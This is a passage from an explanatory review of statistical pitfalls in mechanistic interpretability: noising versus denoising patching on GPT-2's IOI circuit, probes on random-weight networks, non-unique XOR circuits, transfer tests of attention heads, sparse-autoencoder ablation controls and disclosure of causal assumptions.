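Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured both effects for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 IOI prompt pairs. Each corrupted prompt kept the template but had three new names, so no name appeared twice. The table shows six of the heads, with 95% margins of error.

| Head | Role | Denoising effect | Rank | Noising effect | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 9, layer 9 | Name Mover | 2.58 ± 0.07 | 1 | 0.29 ± 0.04 | 12 |
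| Head 6, layer 9 | Name Mover | 1.09 ± 0.06 | 2 | −0.47 ± 0.03 | 142 |
| Head 10, layer 10 | Backup | 0.48 ± 0.03 | 4 | 0.11 ± 0.02 | 20 |
| Head 6, layer 8 | S-Inhibition | −0.02 ± 0.02 | 133 | 1.21 ± 0.06 | 1 |
| Head 5, layer 5 | Helps detect the repeated name | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 19 | 1.08 ± 0.03 | 2 |
| Head 7, layer 10 | Pushes against the right answer | −1.61 ± 0.06 | 144 | −1.25 ± 0.06 | 144 |

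The margins of error are tiny compared with the reversals between the two measures. Head 6 in layer 9 helps the model by one measure and hurts it by the other, and both confidence intervals are far from zero. The two measures' top-ten lists share only four heads.

The reversals make sense given the prompts. Denoising runs the model on the corrupted prompt, which doesn't contain the right name, so a head has to write that name itself to raise the name's score much. The S-Inhibition heads only steer the Name Movers' attention, which doesn't help when the right name isn't there. Noising runs the model on the clean prompt, which does contain the name, so steering matters a great deal.

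The small noising effect of head 9 in layer 9 is probably due more to head 7 in layer 10 than to backup heads taking over, as they do in the example. Ablating any one of the eight backup heads changed head 9's noising effect by at most 0.15, compared with an interaction of −2.28. Head 7's noising effect went from −1.25 to 0.27 when the researchers ablated the three Name Movers, so much of what it does is to oppose them. Cross-interactions are symmetric, so ablating head 7 would raise the Name Movers' joint effect by the same 1.52.

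Interactions also explain why ablating all 144 heads lowers the logit difference less than ablating only the circuit does. Ablating the heads outside the circuit lowers the logit difference by 1.44 if the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 if the circuit is already ablated.

So changing the estimand changes which components a search selects. One researcher could find Name Movers by denoising, while another could find heads that detect the repeated name by noising. Both could split their prompts properly, and both results would replicate. How well the two measures agree also depends on the type of corruption. Their rank correlation was 0.51 for these prompts, but 0.92 when the corrupted prompt only swapped the two names. In GPT-2 medium, with three new names, it was 0.15.

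Some benchmarks can't reveal this problem. Researchers often test circuit-discovery methods on networks compiled from known programs, and the interactions were practically zero in 99 of 129 such networks. Reporting both effects for a trained network takes little extra computation, because the four runs for each pair also give an ordinary confidence interval for the interaction.

### Plausible findings in random networks

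An interval that excludes zero shows that a result isn't sampling noise, but the result may still have nothing to do with what the network learned. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues collect reports of interpretability methods that find plausible explanations in networks with random weights. These methods include maps of important input features, sparse autoencoders and searches for high-level algorithms.

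For their own demonstration, they gave BERT, an early language model, random weights and ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews. Several of the main directions of variation in its activations correlated with whether the review was positive. A simple classifier trained on the activations (a probe) also predicted sentiment better than chance on sentences it hadn't seen.

A probe trained on a random network can predict the sentiment of new sentences. The network still passes on information about which words a sentence contains, and the probe can learn that "awful" indicates negative sentiment. A confidence interval for the probe's accuracy could be valid, but it wouldn't establish that the network has learned to represent sentiment.

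Méloux and colleagues propose testing for this directly. The researcher runs the whole method on the trained network and records a statistic T, such as the probe's accuracy. She then randomises the weights repeatedly, reruns the whole method each time, and computes the p-value as in the permutation tests that repeat a full search.

They tried the test with 20 randomised networks per task:

- **Sentiment.** They trained probes on 1,000 film-review sentences. Every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer was significantly better than the random networks. The gap did tend to grow in later layers.
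- **Parts of speech.** On 500 sentences, only the middle layers were significantly better than the random networks, and the effects were much smaller than in a comparison with guessing.
- **Geography.** They used Pythia-160M to predict the latitude and longitude of named places, and randomised everything except the word embeddings. The final layers did better than the random networks. The paper's figures for the random networks contradict each other, since it describes a change from about 0.12 to 0.38 as a decrease, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

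With 20 random networks, a layer is significant at the 5% level only if it beats all 20, so one random network that scores well by chance can make it fail. The sentiment result therefore doesn't show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. A Bonferroni correction for BERT's 12 layers would require at least 239 random networks for any layer to be significant.

Randomising the whole network tests whether training matters at all, while randomising everything except the word embeddings tests whether the later layers add anything to them. Full randomisation would usually be too easy a test for a patching study. On the IOI task, a random network gives the right and wrong names nearly equal logits, so no head can have much effect on the logit difference, and nearly any head that matters in the trained network would pass. Méloux and colleagues themselves call correcting these artefacts "a very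 low bar".

### When several explanations fit

Méloux and colleagues' deeper concern is identifiability. A quantity is identifiable if different values of it would produce different data. If two explanations predict the same result for every measurement a researcher makes, she can't determine which is right by taking more measurements of the same kind. Méloux and colleagues point out that a component's indirect effect is identifiable, because the network and the intervention are fully specified. Whether the component is the place where the model carries out the task is not identifiable, because the network may have other routes that would suffice.

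Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on a network small enough to check exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Among its subnetworks, they found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on its own. Starting from these circuits, they found 25 interpretations in which the neurons' activations exactly matched a set of logic gates.

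They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for each in the activations. One algorithm checks that at least one input is on and that the inputs aren't both on. The other checks for "A but not B" and for "B but not A", and answers yes if either holds. A match was perfect if changing an intermediate value in the algorithm and making the corresponding change in the network always gave the same output. The researchers found 159 perfect matches, and each algorithm matched several places in the network.

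Some of the 85 circuits may differ only by a neuron that does nothing, so that count could exaggerate the disagreement. The difference between the two algorithms is harder to dismiss, because under one the network computes whether both inputs are on, and under the other it doesn't. All the fits were perfect, so a narrower confidence interval couldn't have shown which algorithm the network uses.

A network with six hidden neurons can't show how common this is in language models. Larger networks have more room for redundancy, but they also allow more kinds of measurement that could rule out explanations. Repeated searches return different but equally good circuits, which suggests that the problem doesn't disappear with size.

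One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. If two circuits both let a researcher predict and control what the network does, she can use either. Méloux and colleagues formalize this pragmatic view in the *Dead Salmons* paper. The researcher specifies a distribution of questions about the network, a class of allowed explanations and a measure of error. The best explanation is the one with the lowest average error over those questions, and the task is identifiable if only one explanation achieves that error, apart from differences she has chosen to ignore.

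This reply works as long as the use matches the questions. In the example with heads A and B, a circuit containing only A reproduces the full score of 2 on clean prompts. That circuit is fine for predicting the answer but a bad guide to removing the behaviour, because B preserves 75% of the score when A is ablated. A researcher who takes the pragmatic view therefore has to name the use in advance and test the explanation on it. Someone who wants to know which algorithm the network runs, rather than how to control it, still has no answer.

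### Heads that matter but don't transfer

Researchers often argue for a component's role by showing that the component is necessary for the behaviour and that the relevant information can be read from its activation. Neither result shows what the activation would do in a different prompt. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) similarly distinguishes whether a concept can be decoded from how altering it changes the output.

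Quirke put attention heads in three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters through four tests:

1. Does ablating the head damage one kind of problem more than others?
2. Can a simple probe read information about the task from its activation?
3. Does restoring the head's own activation on the same prompt repair the damage?
4. Does moving the activation to a prompt that asks for a different calculation make the model do the original one?

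For the top-ranked of the time-arithmetic heads described earlier, restoring its activation while the model read the prompt repaired 82% of the damage, compared with 6% when Quirke restored it only at the answer. The head clearly does something useful before the model answers, but the earlier comparison with subtraction problems showed that its activation didn't carry a specific instruction to add.

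The main results table has eight heads or sets of heads that passed the first three tests in this way, and all eight failed the fourth. In five cases, moving the activation had almost no effect or made the original calculation's answer less likely. In the other three, the effect was no more specific than that of the control activations. (The eight aren't independent, since some of the sets contain heads that are also listed separately.)

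A failed transfer doesn't prove that a head lacks the information, because the method might be unable to transfer it. To check the method, Quirke took a direction already known to represent a task and added it to one model's activations on prompts that didn't specify the task. This raised success from 27% to 80%. The same direction had no effect on prompts that explicitly asked for something else. So the method can supply a missing instruction, but this check doesn't show that it can override an existing one, as the fourth test requires. A small network trained for the purpose gave one example of a successful override in three training runs.

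Quirke's later experiments show the same problem with an interval around a null result. For problems of the form (a ± b) × c, Quirke found a direction that separated addition from subtraction and added it while the model generated its answer. This produced the other operation's answer in none of 32 attempts to switch addition to subtraction and none of 32 attempts at the reverse, so the 95% upper limit on each success rate was 10.9%. That rules out a large effect for this direction at this layer, but not an effect at another layer or a representation spread over many components. The intervention also barely affected the model in one of the two cases, which makes the lack of successes there much less informative.

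Quirke ran the full set of transfer controls on only about eight of the 15 combinations of model and problem type. The study shows that the first three tests can succeed without the fourth, but it doesn't rule out that some head in these models carries a transferable instruction.

### Features that respond to a concept without driving it

Sparse autoencoder features raise a similar problem. Researchers often name a feature after the words it fires on, then treat it as the part of the model responsible for those words. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* tests that inference by splitting the data, with 60% used to train autoencoders at two layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, 20% to interpret the features and 20% to test them.

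For each feature, they found the next word (or word piece) that was most over-represented when the feature fired. They kept the 150 features with the strongest associations at each layer, 600 in all. They then ablated each feature on the test data and measured how much the model's loss increased. The loss is higher when the model gives the right word a lower probability. A feature passed if ablating it increased the loss on its own word, and if that increase exceeded the increase on other words by at least 1.96 standard errors.

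The test data had too few examples for 191 features, and four others had no suitable controls. Of the remaining 405, 45% passed. The controls were features from the same layer that fired about as often and as strongly but had different associated words. When tested on the selected feature's word, 0.5% of the controls passed. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 29 to 58 percentage points.

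A strong association is therefore evidence about a feature's effect, but it is far from enough to establish that effect. More than half of the features failed even though the separate test data prevented a winner's curse. The failures can't be due to reusing the data, though they could be due to a weak test.

The researchers checked whether the test could detect real effects by ablating artificial directions chosen because they should affect a particular word. In the smaller model, 90% of these directions passed the test, compared with 40% of the selected features. The artificial directions may well have had larger effects than typical features, so the test could have missed more than 10% of the features that mattered. In the larger model, ablating the artificial directions often had the wrong relative effect, so the check can't be used to estimate how many real effects the test missed there.

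The pass rate also depended on the type of intervention. When the researchers activated features where they were normally inactive instead of removing them, 65% passed, and 70% passed at least one of the two tests. A claim such as "this is the feature for Monday" can therefore be right about when the feature fires and what activating it does, but wrong about what removing it does.

### Disclosing the assumptions

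Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that papers should state what has to be true for their measurements to support their causal claims. They take the idea from econometrics, where researchers are expected to say why a comparison reveals a cause, and readers can dispute the reasons. For activation patching, they list three assumptions: the chosen components include every causal route, patching doesn't switch on a normally dormant route, and the score captures the behaviour of interest.

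The assumption about dormant routes is the least obvious. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 that patching a direction in activation space can violate it. In a minimal example with two activations, h₁ is 1 or −1 depending on the name in the prompt, but later layers ignore it. Those layers do respond to h₂, which is zero on every real prompt. The name reaches the output by some other route.

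A researcher now patches along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2. The base prompt has activations (−1, 0) and the donor has (1, 0), so their positions along the diagonal differ by √2. The patch adds √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1) to the base, which gives (0, 1). This raises h₂ from 0 to 1 and changes the output. Every such pair gives the same result, so the effect has a standard error of zero. The estimate exactly measures the patch's effect, but the network never uses this direction on a real prompt.

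Lin and Liu audited ten papers from four areas of interpretability to see whether they discuss such assumptions. One person coded the main texts. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some assumptions. The other four stated none. Five papers presented a measure such as faithfulness or an ablation effect as causal support without distinguishing it from the assumptions, and another three did so in part. The two that clearly distinguished them were both critiques of methods.

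Lin and Liu also report an audit in which two coders found no dedicated section in any of 30 papers. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, and an abstract would rarely reveal whether a paper has such a section. The evidence for that finding therefore comes mainly from the ten papers, which Lin and Liu chose deliberately rather than at random. One of them also checked 20 papers, but used abstracts from the same 30.

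The 30-paper audit is more informative about how abstracts present causal claims. Between 19 and 26 of the 30 treated a validation measure as causal support, depending on how the researchers resolved disagreements between coders. The coders' agreement on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions was low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Lin and Liu take this as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but unclear coding rules could also explain it.

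They propose that a paper should:

- say in the abstract whether it makes a causal claim;
- name the strategy that supports the claim;
- list the assumptions in a numbered section;
- for each core assumption, give a test, a sensitivity analysis or a finding that would count against it;
- explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

Lin and Liu consider the objection that interpretability is engineering and doesn't need the methods of causal science. They reply that the rules apply only to papers that use causal language. They also accept that the section could become boilerplate, and suggest that reviewers check whether it contains real assumptions and ways to test them.

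The proposal is most useful for claims that go beyond a measured effect. A paper that reports only the average effect of patching a head needs few further assumptions once it has specified the intervention, the score and the prompts. If the paper calls that head the most important one, a sensitivity analysis can consist of reporting a second number. For head 9 in layer 9, for example, the noising effect is about a ninth of the denoising effect, and 11 other heads have larger noising effects.
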